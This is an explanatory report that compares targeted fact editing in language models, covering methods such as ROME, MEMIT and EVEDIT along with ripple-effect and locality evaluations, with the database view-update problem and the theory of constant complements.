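# Coherent belief edits in language models and the database view-update problem

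## What a targeted edit is, and how databases separate stored facts from derived ones

Model editing means changing what a trained language model outputs about a particular fact without retraining it. A developer might use it to correct an error or to replace the name of a chief executive who has left. Such a change is a targeted edit, meaning it should alter one fact and leave unrelated facts alone. But facts depend on one another. When a person changes employer, the city where she works may change too, and so may the answer to any question that depends on that city. The ripple effect of an edit is the set of other facts that should change with it.

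Database researchers have worked on a similar difficulty since the 1970s. A database stores some facts and computes others from them, and users sometimes ask to change a computed one. The analogy between these requests and targeted edits is this report's own, not a result from either field. Its obvious weakness is that a database's designer declares which facts are stored, while nobody has done this for a language model.

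### How a language model answers a factual question

A language model takes a text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model gives "Seattle" a high probability. It computes this probability with a stack of layers rather than looking it up in a list of landmarks and cities. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small feed-forward network (MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to each token's hidden state, a vector that is updated from layer to layer.

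Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of the network that supply the object. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its value from the normal run, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points on average. MLP outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6.

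From this they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output stored properties of it, which attention in later layers copies to the end of the prompt. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes the MLP's part as two operations. For "Michael Jordan", the network first combines features of the two names into one feature for the person, then retrieves associated facts such as "plays basketball". According to the summary of earlier work in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), the last attention layer selects the attribute the prompt calls for.

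The location varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traces recall in models built on the Qwen architecture mainly to early attention layers, and recommends that editing methods target those layers instead.

### Changing the weights

Most weight editors first find the layers that supply the answer, then change their weights until the model outputs the new object. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built on their tracing results, changes one matrix, $W$, in one MLP layer. It treats $W$ as a store of key-value pairs, in which a key vector representing a subject retrieves a value vector representing the subject's properties. The edit takes three steps.

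1. Run the model on short texts that end in the subject's name and average the activations at the last token. The result is the key, $k_*$.
2. Search for a value, $v_*$, that makes the model output the new object when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. A penalty term keeps the model's predictions for "[subject] is a" close to what they were.
3. Write the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

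Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it in the update keeps changes to the values of other keys as small as possible. Every other fact therefore enters the calculation only as something to preserve, and there is no term for facts that should change along with the edited one. If those facts do change, it is a by-product of the vector found in step 2.

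ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) builds on it with MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new key-value pairs, instead of imposing an exact condition on one key as ROME does.

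Low-rank fine-tuning skips the first stage. Fine-tuning means continued training on new examples. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) describes the low-rank version (LoRA), which freezes the original matrix and trains only an added matrix $\Delta W = BA$, the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this leaves about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. *CounterMoral* (2026) notes that LoRA is not specifically an editing technique and uses it as a secondary baseline. In the settings that *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) chose for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ROME changed layer 5 and MEMIT changed layers 4 to 8, while the low-rank adapters went into every layer.

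### The three usual tests

Suppose a model correctly answers that Ana works at Norte Lab, that Norte Lab is in Porto, and that a second laboratory, Sud Lab, is in Lyon. It also answers "Porto" when asked which city Ana works in. Ana then takes a job at Sud Lab, and an engineer edits the model with the triple (Ana, works at, Sud Lab). Evaluators usually check three things after such an edit.

| Test | Example prompt | Answer that passes |
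|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt (efficacy, reliability) | "Ana works at" | Sud Lab |
| Paraphrase (generalization) | "Ana's employer is" | Sud Lab |
| Locality (specificity) | "Bruno works at" | Norte Lab, as before |

Subjects like Bruno, a colleague who has not moved, make the locality test hard. An earlier benchmark, zsRE, checked locality on randomly chosen facts. Meng and colleagues found that its scores were largely insensitive to damage, with seven editing methods all scoring between 23.2% and 24.9%. They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to install. Its locality prompts concern neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old object is true and should stay true. An edit succeeds on CounterFact if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. ROME on GPT-2 XL succeeded on 100.0% of edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases, and the old object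 stayed more probable for 75.4% of neighbours, compared with 78.1% before editing. With 10,000 edits at once in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on edited prompts, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighbours, down from 83.5% on neighbours before editing.

These are good scores, but a model could match them while still placing Ana in Porto. Her city is an entailed fact, meaning that it must be true given where she works and where the laboratory is. None of the three prompts in the table tests it. Locality can even count against a coherent edit. *ROSE* (2026) defines it as the share of locality prompts on which the edited model gives the same answer as the original. If that set included "Ana works in the city of", a model that still answered "Porto" would pass that prompt and one that answered "Lyon" would fail. The test's quality therefore depends on how well somebody decides beforehand which facts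 are unrelated.

Some evaluations add a fourth measure, portability. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as accuracy on questions one step of reasoning away from the edit, which would include Ana's city. Not all evaluations measure it yet. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that some datasets do not support every metric, and *ROSE* (November 2026) defines only the usual three. Multi-hop benchmarks extend this test with questions that chain two or more facts.

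An edit can fail to change even the simplest entailed fact, the same statement in reverse. Meng and colleagues state that MEMIT must process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". Editors of this kind receive a sentence but typically optimise only the probability of the object given the subject and relation. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that this is not equivalent to making the model use the statement as knowledge.

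### Base facts, views and constraints

A relational database keeps the two kinds of fact apart by design. Base facts are rows that it stores directly. A view is a table defined by a query, and the system works out its rows from the base facts. In Datalog, a query language made of rules, Ana's small world looks like this:

```
works_at(Ana, Norte Lab)
located_in(Norte Lab, Porto)
located_in(Sud Lab, Lyon)

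works_in(P, C) :- works_at(P, L), located_in(L, C)
```

The first three lines are base facts. The last is a rule that person P works in city C if P works at some laboratory L and L is in C (":-" means "if"). From these, the system derives works_in(Ana, Porto). In *Programmable View Update Strategies on Relations*, Tran, Kato and Hu (2019) specify that a stored relation can never be at the head of a rule and that any relation at the head of a rule is derived. The row that puts Ana in Porto therefore exists only if the rows that support it do.

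Research on model editing uses rules of the same form. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) describes cases where two relations together imply a third. In one example, two edits linked by such a rule can each change the model's answer when asked what language *Hamlet* was written in.

A database usually also has integrity constraints, which are rules that every permitted state must satisfy. Two natural ones here are that each person has one employer and each laboratory is in one city. If someone added works_at(Ana, Sud Lab) without removing the old row, Ana would have two employers, which the first constraint forbids, and the view would place her in both Porto and Lyon. MEMIT applies a weaker version of this constraint, since no two requests in a batch may give the same subject and relation different objects. This rule covers only the requests in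 the batch, not the model's other outputs about Ana.

### Two directions of change

When Ana moves to Sud Lab, the database replaces the stored fact works_at(Ana, Norte Lab) with works_at(Ana, Sud Lab). Running the query again then gives her city, and the only possible result is Lyon. Updating a view after a change to the stored facts is called view maintenance. *Dynamic Aspects*, a chapter in the database textbook by Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu, presents it mainly as a matter of efficiency, because recomputing a large view after a small change is wasteful. The system can first check whether a change is relevant. For instance, recording the city of a newly opened laboratory affects the view only if somebody already works there.

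Now let the request concern the derived fact: "Ana works in Lyon." The view has no row of its own to overwrite, so the system must find a change to the base facts that produces the requested row. Such a change is a translation, and finding one is the view-update problem. Here there are at least two:

- Ana changed employer: replace works_at(Ana, Norte Lab) with works_at(Ana, Sud Lab).
- The laboratory moved: replace located_in(Norte Lab, Porto) with located_in(Norte Lab, Lyon).

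She might also have joined a third laboratory in Lyon that the database has never recorded, which could have any name. *Dynamic Aspects* makes the same point with a view that shows one column of a two-column table. Adding a row to the view doesn't specify the value in the hidden column, so many different updates to the base table would fit.

Formal conditions narrow the choice of translation but don't settle it. Tran and colleagues require that an unchanged view leave the base facts unchanged, and that running the query on the updated base facts return exactly the view the user requested. If Ana is the only employee, both translations meet these conditions. If Bruno also works at Norte Lab, the second condition rules out moving the laboratory, because Bruno would then appear in Lyon too, an unrequested change that database researchers call a side effect on the view. The condition selects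 the translation that fits the literal request, even if the laboratory did move and Bruno's city really changed.

The data alone can't determine how to carry out a change requested through a view. In *Choosing a View Update Translator by Dialog at View Definition Time* (1986), Keller called the problem "inherently ambiguous" and proposed asking the database administrator a series of questions when the view is set up, then using the answers to handle later requests. *Dynamic Aspects* gives an example in which two requests each delete one row from a view of the same table but need different changes because they mean different things. A company's employee table records each person's department and position in the company baseball league. Deleting Joe from a view of the sales department normally means deleting his record, while deleting him from a view of the baseball players should only take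 him off the team.

The Ana view joins two tables and then drops the laboratory column. *The View Update Problem Revisited* (2012) describes updates through views of this type as a long-standing open issue and offers a general solution in one setting. *Improving Unstructured Data Quality via Updatable Extracted Views* (2025) still lists updates with multiple translations, and views that cannot be updated, among the research challenges.

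### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

For a model editor, (Ana, works at, Sud Lab) and (Ana, works in, Lyon) have the same form: a subject, a relation and an object. ROME would handle the second as it handles the first, by computing a key for Ana and a value that makes the model output "Lyon", without determining whether Ana changed jobs or her laboratory moved. The edited model might then answer that Ana works at Norte Lab, that Norte Lab is in Porto and that Ana works in Lyon. The database above cannot represent that combination.

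The same ambiguity arises in model editing. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of an edit stating that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and it is unclear what probability the edited model should then give to Obama's being American. They treat this as a problem about possible worlds, inherited from philosophy, but it has the form of a view update because the request specifies a consequence without specifying the facts it should follow from.

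The analogy fails on how facts are stored. Meng and colleagues consider the lack of a fixed schema an advantage of language models, but it also means that no schema separates base facts from derived ones. A model may produce "Porto" by combining Ana's employer with the employer's address, or it may have seen "Ana works in Porto" many times in training and stored that association separately. It may do both, depending on the wording of the prompt. In the second case, even the easy direction of update becomes uncertain, because the model never computed Ana's city from her employer and so won't recompute it when her employer changes. A model's answer is also a probability, whereas a database row is either present or absent. For such reasons, Mousavi and Termehchy (2023), in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, argue that language models are approximate models of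 factual information, not knowledge bases.

Mousavi and Termehchy do draw a related comparison, between repairing a database that violates its constraints and repairing a model. An inconsistent database usually has many possible repairs, and a common heuristic is to keep those that differ least from the original. They expect models to have many possible repairs too, and suggest using the same heuristic. In Ana's case, the heuristic does not favor either translation, because each replaces exactly one row.

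*EVEDIT* (2024) defines an edit relative to a "deduction anchor", the part of current knowledge that the editor assumes will stay true. If the anchor includes the location of Norte Lab, "Ana works in Lyon" must mean that she has a new employer, but if it includes her employer instead, the lab must have moved. Database theorists had a related concept called the complement, which is information that, together with a view, is enough to reconstruct the whole database.

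## Holding a chosen part of the database fixed

The request "Ana works in Lyon" has a definite meaning once either her employer or the laboratories' addresses must stay fixed. One position in database theory is that a requested change to any view is well defined only once somebody has specified what must not change. Bancilhon and Spyratos (1981) developed this idea into a general theory in *Update Semantics of Relational Views*. Because the theory deals only with states and functions between them, not with any particular query language, it also offers a precise way to ask what an edit to a language model leaves open.

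### Translating an update with a constant complement

Let $S$ be the set of all database states that satisfy the integrity constraints. A view is a function $f$, and $f(s)$ is what the user sees when the database is in state $s$. A view update $u$ turns one view state into another. The system needs a function $T$ that changes the database itself, and Bancilhon and Spyratos accept $T$ as a translation of $u$ if it meets two conditions, the same ones that Tran and colleagues use:

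- $fT = uf$. The changed database produces exactly the requested view.
- If $uf(s) = f(s)$, then $T(s) = s$. A request that changes nothing in the view changes nothing in the database.

Several translations can meet both conditions, but holding a complement fixed leaves at most one. A complement of $f$ is a second view, $g$, such that $f(s)$ and $g(s)$ together determine $s$ uniquely.

In Ana's database, the view $f$ is the table of people and the cities they work in. The address table, which lists laboratories and their cities, is a complement of $f$ as long as no city has two laboratories. The view lists Ana in Porto and the address table lists the laboratory there, so together they identify her laboratory. If a second laboratory opened in Porto, the address table would stop being a complement, because two states could differ only in which Porto laboratory employs Ana, and both tables would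 be the same in each state.

Given a complement, Bancilhon and Spyratos define the translation as

$$T_u = (f \times g)^{-1}(uf \times g)$$

where $f \times g$ is the function that takes a state $s$ to the pair $(f(s), g(s))$. The formula amounts to three steps.

1. Compute the pair $(f(s), g(s))$ for the current state.
2. Apply the requested update to the view and leave the complement alone, which gives $(uf(s), g(s))$.
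3. Find the database state that produces this new pair, and move to it.

No two states share a pair, so step 3 finds at most one state. With the addresses fixed, the new pair places both Ana and Sud Lab in Lyon, and the only matching state has Ana working at Sud Lab.

Sometimes no state matches, and the system must reject the request. Suppose the designer holds the employment table fixed instead. This table is a complement if every laboratory has at least one employee, because the view then reveals every address. If Ana and Bruno both work at Norte Lab, a user cannot move Ana to Lyon and leave Bruno in Porto, because their laboratory has only one city.

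### Three correct answers to one request

Bancilhon and Spyratos give the example of a table that records each product's cost, sale price, profit and profit rate. Its constraints are that profit equals sale price minus cost, that profit rate equals profit divided by cost, and that the sale price is never below the cost. The view shows only products and costs, and a user lowers every cost by 10 percent. For a product that costs 100 and sells for 150, the result depends on the complement:

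| Held fixed | Cost | Sale price | Profit | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the update) | 100 | 150 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Sale price | 90 | 150 | 60 | 0.667 |
| Profit | 90 | 140 | 50 | 0.556 |
| Profit rate | 90 | 135 | 45 | 0.5 |

All three outcomes satisfy every constraint and show the user exactly the requested costs, so checking consistency isn't enough to choose between them. A shop that has already printed its catalogue would hold the sale price fixed, while a contractor who charges cost plus a set fee would hold the profit fixed. Bancilhon and Spyratos therefore describe a complement as an update policy that depends on the application.

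The policy also determines which requests the system can carry out. If the cost rises to 160, keeping the sale price at 150 would violate the rule against selling below cost, so the system must refuse. Keeping the profit fixed gives a price of 210, and keeping the profit rate fixed gives 240. More generally, one complement is smaller than another if it can be computed from the other but not the reverse. Bancilhon and Spyratos prove that any update translatable with the larger complement is also translatable with the smaller one, with the same result. Smaller complements are therefore preferable, other things being equal.

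### Why no complement is the neutral one

Bancilhon and Spyratos show that a view has a unique minimal complement only in two trivial cases, when it always shows the same thing or when it reveals the whole database. For any other view, there is no single minimal complement that a system could use by default, so someone has to choose one.

Brennan (2022), in *Re-looking at the View Update Problem*, gives a small example that shows the reason. A table can contain only the rows *a* and *b*, so it has four possible states: both rows, *a* alone, *b* alone, and empty. The view shows whether *a* is present, and the obvious complement shows whether *b* is.

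Bancilhon and Spyratos construct a rival complement by taking two states that the view already tells apart and giving them a single new value in the complement. Brennan does this with *a* alone and *b* alone. The remaining two states, both rows and empty, can then be merged in the same way. The resulting complement shows only whether the number of rows is odd or even. It has two possible values, like the obvious complement, and neither complement can be computed from the other.

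A user deletes *a* from a table that contains rows *a* and *b*. If the presence of *b* stays fixed, *b* remains. If the parity of the row count stays fixed, the new table must lack *a* and have an even number of rows, so the system deletes *b* as well. Both translations meet all the formal conditions, so only somebody who knows what the rows mean can tell that the second is absurd.

A computer can help with part of the choice. Cosmadakis (1982), in the MIT master's thesis *Translating Updates of Relational Database Views*, studied single tables in which both the view and the complement are selections of columns. An algorithm can find a complement without redundant columns in polynomial time. It starts with all the columns, tries removing each in turn, and discards it if the rest still form a complement. The result can depend on the order in which it tries the columns. On the price table,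 the same kind of elimination would leave the product name and whichever of the sale price, the profit and the profit rate it tried last.

Finding the complement with the fewest columns is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every table unless P = NP. Cosmadakis proves this by turning a logical formula into a table. Each variable in the formula gets two columns, one for "true" and one for "false", and every complement must include at least one of them. The dependencies between columns allow a complement with only one column per variable exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. A fast method for finding the smallest complement would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. Such a method still would not determine the policy, because the three complements in the price example have two columns each.

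### Every reversible policy holds something fixed

If the set of updates that users may make meets two conditions, the main theorem of Bancilhon and Spyratos rules out translating those updates without a complement.

- Updates compose. A user who may make two updates may also make them as one combined update, and the database ends up in the same state either way.
- Users can cancel updates. After any permitted update, some other permitted update returns the view to its earlier state.

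Under these demands, holding a complement constant gives a well-behaved way of translating the whole set of updates, provided each one is translatable. Conversely, every well-behaved way of translating such a set holds some complement constant, even if its designer never thought of one.

The proof of the converse constructs the complement. It puts two database states in the same group if some translated update leads from one to the other, and defines $g(s)$ as the group that contains $s$. Because users can cancel updates, there is then also a translated update that leads back. Translated updates never leave a group, so $g$ stays constant. The group and the view together also identify the state. If two states in one group have the same view, the translated update that leads from one to the other leaves the view unchanged. By the second condition on translations, that update also leaves the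 database unchanged, so the two states are the same.

Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update semantics and relational views"*, objected to requiring cancellation. Without that requirement, other reasonable translations become acceptable, and Keller presented one that preserves no complement.

Ana's database provides such a case. Suppose Porto has two laboratories and a user deletes "Ana works in Porto" from the view. The natural translation deletes the row that gives her employer. If the user then adds "Ana works in Porto" again, the view returns to its earlier state, so composition and the second condition on translations together require the database to do the same. But the system no longer has a record of which laboratory employed her. Many designers would still accept the deletion.

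Brennan attributes part of this dispute to different assumptions about users. Keller assumes users can see the underlying database as well as the view, while Bancilhon and Spyratos assume they see only the view. The demand for cancellation is more compelling in the second setting, because users who cannot see the hidden information cannot restore it.

Gottlob, Paolini and Zicari (1985), in *Properties and Update Semantics of Consistent Views*, describe realistic views whose updates do not keep a complement constant, and extend the theory to them by allowing an update to lose part of the information in the complement. Lechtenbörger's *The Impact of the Constant Complement Approach Towards View Updating* (2003) supports keeping the complement constant. It shows that translators with a constant complement exist exactly when users can undo every view update through further view updates, and argues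 that other updates are unintuitive for users.

Holding the complement constant can be very restrictive, however. An example in *Dynamic Aspects* has the same structure as a table of people, employers and phone numbers, where the view shows people and employers and the complement shows people and phone numbers. A user can change Ana's employer, but can't add or remove a person, because that would also change the complement, which must stay fixed.

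### Keeping every minimal outcome

In *On the Semantics of Updates in Databases* (1983), Fagin, Ullman and Vardi instead proposed that the system make the smallest change that accommodates the new information. If several changes are minimal, the system keeps all the resulting databases as possibilities.

*Dynamic Aspects* explains how this works when a database is a list of logical sentences. To insert a new sentence, the system finds each subset of the old list that is consistent with it but would become inconsistent if any other old sentence were added. Suppose the rules and constraints are protected from change, and the new sentence is "Ana works in Lyon". It conflicts with the combination of "Ana works at Norte Lab" and "Norte Lab is in Porto", but either sentence can stay if the other is removed. Both outcomes are minimal changes, so the system keeps both. The updated database implies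 that Ana works in Lyon and that one of the two old sentences is still true, but it doesn't determine which.

This reflects exactly what the request left open, but the database no longer determines who employs Ana or where Norte Lab is. The number of possibilities can also grow rapidly with repeated updates. Even the first request may have many minimal updates. *The View-Update Problem for Indefinite Databases* (2012) notes that many different database updates commonly satisfy one request.

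The outcome also depends on how the list divides up its information. If one sentence stated both that Ana works at Norte Lab and that Norte Lab is in Porto, the system would have to drop the whole sentence and lose both facts. *Dynamic Aspects* points out that equivalent databases can therefore respond differently to the same update. This is a particular problem for language models, because nobody has written their knowledge as a list of sentences, and there may be no correct way to divide it.

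A designer can narrow the possibilities by ranking the sentences. If addresses rank above employment, the system deletes Ana's job at Norte Lab and keeps the lab's address in Porto. *Dynamic Aspects* notes that the same mechanism can handle view updates if keeping the complement fixed has the highest priority. The designer still has to choose a complement, but does so by choosing a ranking. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, made a related criticism in *Notes on "On the semantics of updates in databases"* (1983), a response to a preliminary version of that paper by Fagin, Ullman and Vardi. He pointed out that they had not discussed what follows when a view has many complements, and he compared preferring one of them to choosing a coordinate system.

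### A triple does not determine the outcome

The edit "Obama and Trudeau are compatriots", an example from Hase and colleagues, is a single triple that doesn't specify whose country should change. Let the base facts be each man's country, and let the view show only whether the two countries are the same. Holding Obama's country fixed makes both men American, and holding Trudeau's fixed makes both Canadian. Hase and colleagues discuss the philosopher David Lewis's proposal to choose the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. Here, either choice changes one man's country. The method of Fagin, Ullman and Vardi would keep both alternatives.

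Holding one man's country fixed gives a definite result, but that country is a complement in the strict sense only if there are just two possible countries. If there are three, and Obama is American and the men are not compatriots, Trudeau could come from either of the other two, so the view and Obama's country together do not determine the state of the database.

No other complement would make "Obama and Trudeau are compatriots" translatable from every state either. With three countries, there are six ways for the men to come from different countries and only three ways for them to come from the same one. Under a constant complement, the edit must take different states with the same view to different results, but here there are six starting states and only three possible results. Any policy for this edit therefore loses information, as the translations Keller defended do. If a later edit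 stated that the men were not compatriots, nothing in the edited database would show that Trudeau had been Canadian.

Edits that deny a fact often leave just as much undecided. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street, and many answers are about equally plausible. This makes it hard to build a test set. Evaluators usually sort other facts into those the edit entails, which should change, and neutral ones, which should not. Hase and colleagues argue that the entailed set is sometimes nearly impossible to produce because nobody knows what follows from the edit. They list this among twelve open problems with model editing.

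### Deduction anchors

*EVEDIT* proposes the closest counterpart to a complement in research on language models, the deduction anchor. It counts a statement as part of a model's knowledge, $\mathcal K$, if the model gives the corresponding answer a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. The anchor is a subset of $\mathcal K$, and the editing boundary contains everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. The editor removes from $\mathcal K$ each statement whose negation lies inside the boundary, adds the edit, and then adds all the consequences of the resulting statements.

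With a bad anchor, the result contains a contradiction, from which every statement follows in classical logic. *EVEDIT* proves that two obvious choices of anchor have this problem. We can see why in Ana's case if the edit is "Ana works in Lyon".

- With an empty anchor, the edit contradicts neither "Ana works at Norte Lab" nor "Norte Lab is in Porto" on its own. The editor removes neither, and together they still imply that Ana works in Porto.
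- With the largest anchor, the editor keeps every statement that the edit does not contradict on its own. That again includes both statements, so the conflict is already present inside the boundary.

The proof covers any edit that conflicts with two known statements taken together but not with either one alone. According to *EVEDIT*, most researchers on model editing implicitly assume an empty anchor and so expect only paraphrases of the edit to change, while an earlier benchmark of ripple effects implicitly uses the largest anchor.

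An anchor and a complement both make explicit what the editor holds fixed, but an anchor is weaker. A complement applies to every state of the database and, together with the view, determines that state completely. An anchor is a set of particular facts chosen for one edit, and it may leave many questions open. This weakness is also an advantage for model editing, because an anchor has to work only once, from the current state. With "Obama is American" as the anchor, the compatriots edit has a clear consequence for Trudeau, even though no complement could translate that edit from every state. However, an anchor doesn't guarantee that the edit can be undone later.

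To test whether missing anchors matter, *EVEDIT* gave models prompts such as "A is located near to B", where A and B were cities in different countries, and then asked which country A was in. The new statement could mean that A is in B's country, that B is in A's, or that two distant countries are neighbours. The probability of the models' top answer fell, and appeared to fall more in models with stronger reasoning. This fits the explanation that the models had no way to determine which of their earlier facts to keep, although an implausible sentence in the prompt might also reduce their confidence for other reasons.

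*EVEDIT* addresses this by describing an event instead of giving a bare triple. GPT-3.5-turbo removed CounterFact edits that could not come true in the future and wrote descriptions for the remaining 15,157. One describes the musician Toko Yasuda as a professional violinist until 2023 who discovered the piano in 2024 and is preparing a solo concert for 2025. The description gives the change of instrument a date and a reason, so Yasuda's earlier career as a violinist can stay true. Models were more certain of their answers when the prompt included such a description than when it gave only the bare fact. Many of the questions came from the event descriptions, which could explain part of this gain, but certainty also rose in a second test with questions generated only from the triples.

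Storing the events in a model's weights was much harder. *EVEDIT* edited Llama 2 7B Chat and used an automatic metric to score how consistent its answers were with the event, on a scale from 0 to 1. ROME and MEMIT can't process a paragraph, so they received each event as several triples. GRACE stores replacement hidden states in an external codebook. *EVEDIT*'s own method, Self-Edit, has the original model write questions about the event and answer them with the description in view, then fine-tunes the model to recite the event before each answer. These are the scores for questions that the event does answer:

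| Method | 1 event | 10 events |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.347 | 0.349 |
| ROME | 0.344 | 0.336 |
| MEMIT | 0.342 | 0.340 |
| GRACE (better setting) | 0.441 | 0.443 |
| Self-Edit | 0.523 | 0.519 |
| Event in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.662 |

Even with a clearer request, ROME and MEMIT did no better than the unedited model, and they made its text much less natural. Putting the events in the prompt worked best when there were few of them, but with 59 events the score fell to 0.495, below Self-Edit's 0.523.

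One of the benchmark's five questions about each event cannot be answered from the description, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practised, and the correct response is "I don't know". On these questions, Self-Edit had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.308 out of 1. A model that invents an answer goes beyond its anchor. However, *EVEDIT* never lists the anchors explicitly, so the scores do not directly show whether the facts that should have stayed fixed did. The paper acknowledges that vague descriptions can still leave an edit ambiguous, and that it did not try anchors selected by hand.

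*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024) also moves from triples to events. It argues that real updates usually come from events, and that one event can change several entailed triples at once. *Risk-Controlled Event-Driven Cascading Updates for Knowledge Graph Consistency Restoration* (2026) applies a similar idea to knowledge graphs, which are databases of triples. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to control the uncertainty of a whole chain of updates.

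### Do locality tests choose a complement?

Locality tests also specify what must stay the same, so they might amount to an undeclared complement. If a model's state is its answers to all possible prompts, the view is its answer to the edited prompt, and $g$ is its answers to the locality prompts, then $g$ is a complement only if the view and $g$ together determine all the other answers. The neighbour prompts in CounterFact are far from meeting this condition. For example, knowing that Bruno still works at Norte Lab does not determine where Norte Lab is or which city Ana works in.

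At the other extreme, an evaluator could require every answer except the edited one to stay the same. If any combination of answers is a permitted state, the other answers form a complement, and every edit is translatable but has no ripple effects. If only coherent combinations are permitted, the other answers determine that Ana works in Porto, so no edit can change that answer. A model that changes it anyway, with perfect locality, becomes incoherent.

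Between these extremes, a locality set can choose one translation over another. For the edit "Ana works in Lyon", the choice depends on which of two prompts the set includes:

| Answers that must not change | Coherent outcomes that pass |
|---|---|
| Norte Lab's city | Ana changed employer |
| Ana's employer | Norte Lab moved |
| Both | None |
| Neither | Either of the two |

In the top two rows, the locality set has the same effect as a deduction anchor. But whoever compiled it may have included a prompt only because it looked unrelated to the edit, without intending to decide what had happened to Ana. In some cases, then, locality tests implicitly determine what is held fixed, though this is usually only part of a complement.

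Answers outside that fragment can change without affecting the score. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) used 3,516 edits to biographical facts to look for such changes in how models represent demographic groups. In one example, a gender-related edit with MEMIT led GPT-J to write biased text.

The incoherent model described earlier, which places Ana in Lyon but her employer in Porto, passes in all four rows of the table. These locality tests can't catch the error because they compare each answer with its own earlier value, and the error is an inconsistency among three answers. To detect it, an evaluator needs the rule that connects a person's employer, the employer's address and the city where the person works.

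## Enforcing rules between facts

An edit that places Ana in Lyon but leaves her laboratory in Porto breaks the rule that people work in the city where their laboratory is. On one account, an edit is coherent if every rule linking facts still holds afterwards. This is a weaker requirement than keeping a complement constant, because when a rule excludes a combination of facts, there are usually several ways to change the facts so that they satisfy it.

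### Dependencies, symmetry and transitivity

A functional dependency is a rule that one value determines another, such as each person having only one employer. Language models enforce this rule to some extent automatically, because the probabilities of all possible continuations of "Ana works at" must add up to one, so raising the probability of "Sud Lab" lowers the rest. But this holds only for that prompt. It is also wrong for relations that allow several values, because learning that Ana has a sister shouldn't remove the fact that she has a brother.

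Marriage is a symmetric relation, so if Ana is married to Bruno, Bruno is married to Ana. Suppose each person may have only one spouse, and an edit changes Ana's husband from Carlos to Bruno. Symmetry then requires a new entry that gives Ana as Bruno's wife, and the entry that gives her as Carlos's wife must be deleted.

Location is transitive, so a laboratory in Porto is also in Portugal and in Europe. Moving it to Lyon changes the country but not the continent, so even under a strict rule, not everything connected to the edited fact has to change. The rule for Ana's city is slightly different because it chains two relations to give a third. Most rules that researchers have applied to language models have this form.

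### Rejecting a change or repairing the database

A database can respond to a violation in two ways. Teniente and Urpí, in *On the Abductive or Deductive Nature of Database Schema Validation and Update*, illustrate both with a database of job applicants, each of whom must have an account. They write every constraint as a rule for deriving a violation:

```
violation(X) :- applicant(X), not has_account(X)
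```

Suppose Peter is an applicant and a user tries to delete Peter's account. The system derives a violation and rejects the deletion. This protects the database, but the user may not know what else to change to make the request acceptable.

The system can instead look for a repair, meaning further changes that make the request permissible. If a user adds Claire as an applicant, the system can add an account for her. One repair can require another. Every candidate must be an applicant, so adding Claire as a candidate would require both an application and an account. The system rejects the request only if it finds no repair.

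Weight editors such as ROME do neither, since no step tests whether the model's answers obey a rule afterwards.

### Finding base changes by abduction

Checking a constraint is a matter of deduction, which goes from facts and rules to their consequences. Abduction goes the other way: it starts from a desired consequence and looks for facts that would produce it. Teniente and Urpí treat view updating as abduction. Let $F$ be the base facts, $R$ the rules (including rules for how changes in base facts affect derived ones), and $u$ the requested change. The system searches for a set $T$ of insertions and deletions of base facts such that

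$$F \cup R \cup T \models u,$$

which means that $u$ follows from the three together. A solution is minimal if no proper subset of $T$ is also a solution. To enforce the constraints, the system additionally requires that $T$ introduce no violation.

To make "Ana works in Lyon" true, the system needs a laboratory $L$ such that Ana works at $L$ and $L$ is in Lyon. The search finds the three translations described earlier. If $L$ is Sud Lab, only Ana's job there is missing, and adding it gives her two employers, so the system deletes her old job. If $L$ is Norte Lab, only the Lyon address is missing, and the system replaces the old address with it. If $L$ is an unrecorded laboratory, the system adds its address and Ana's job there, and deletes her old job.

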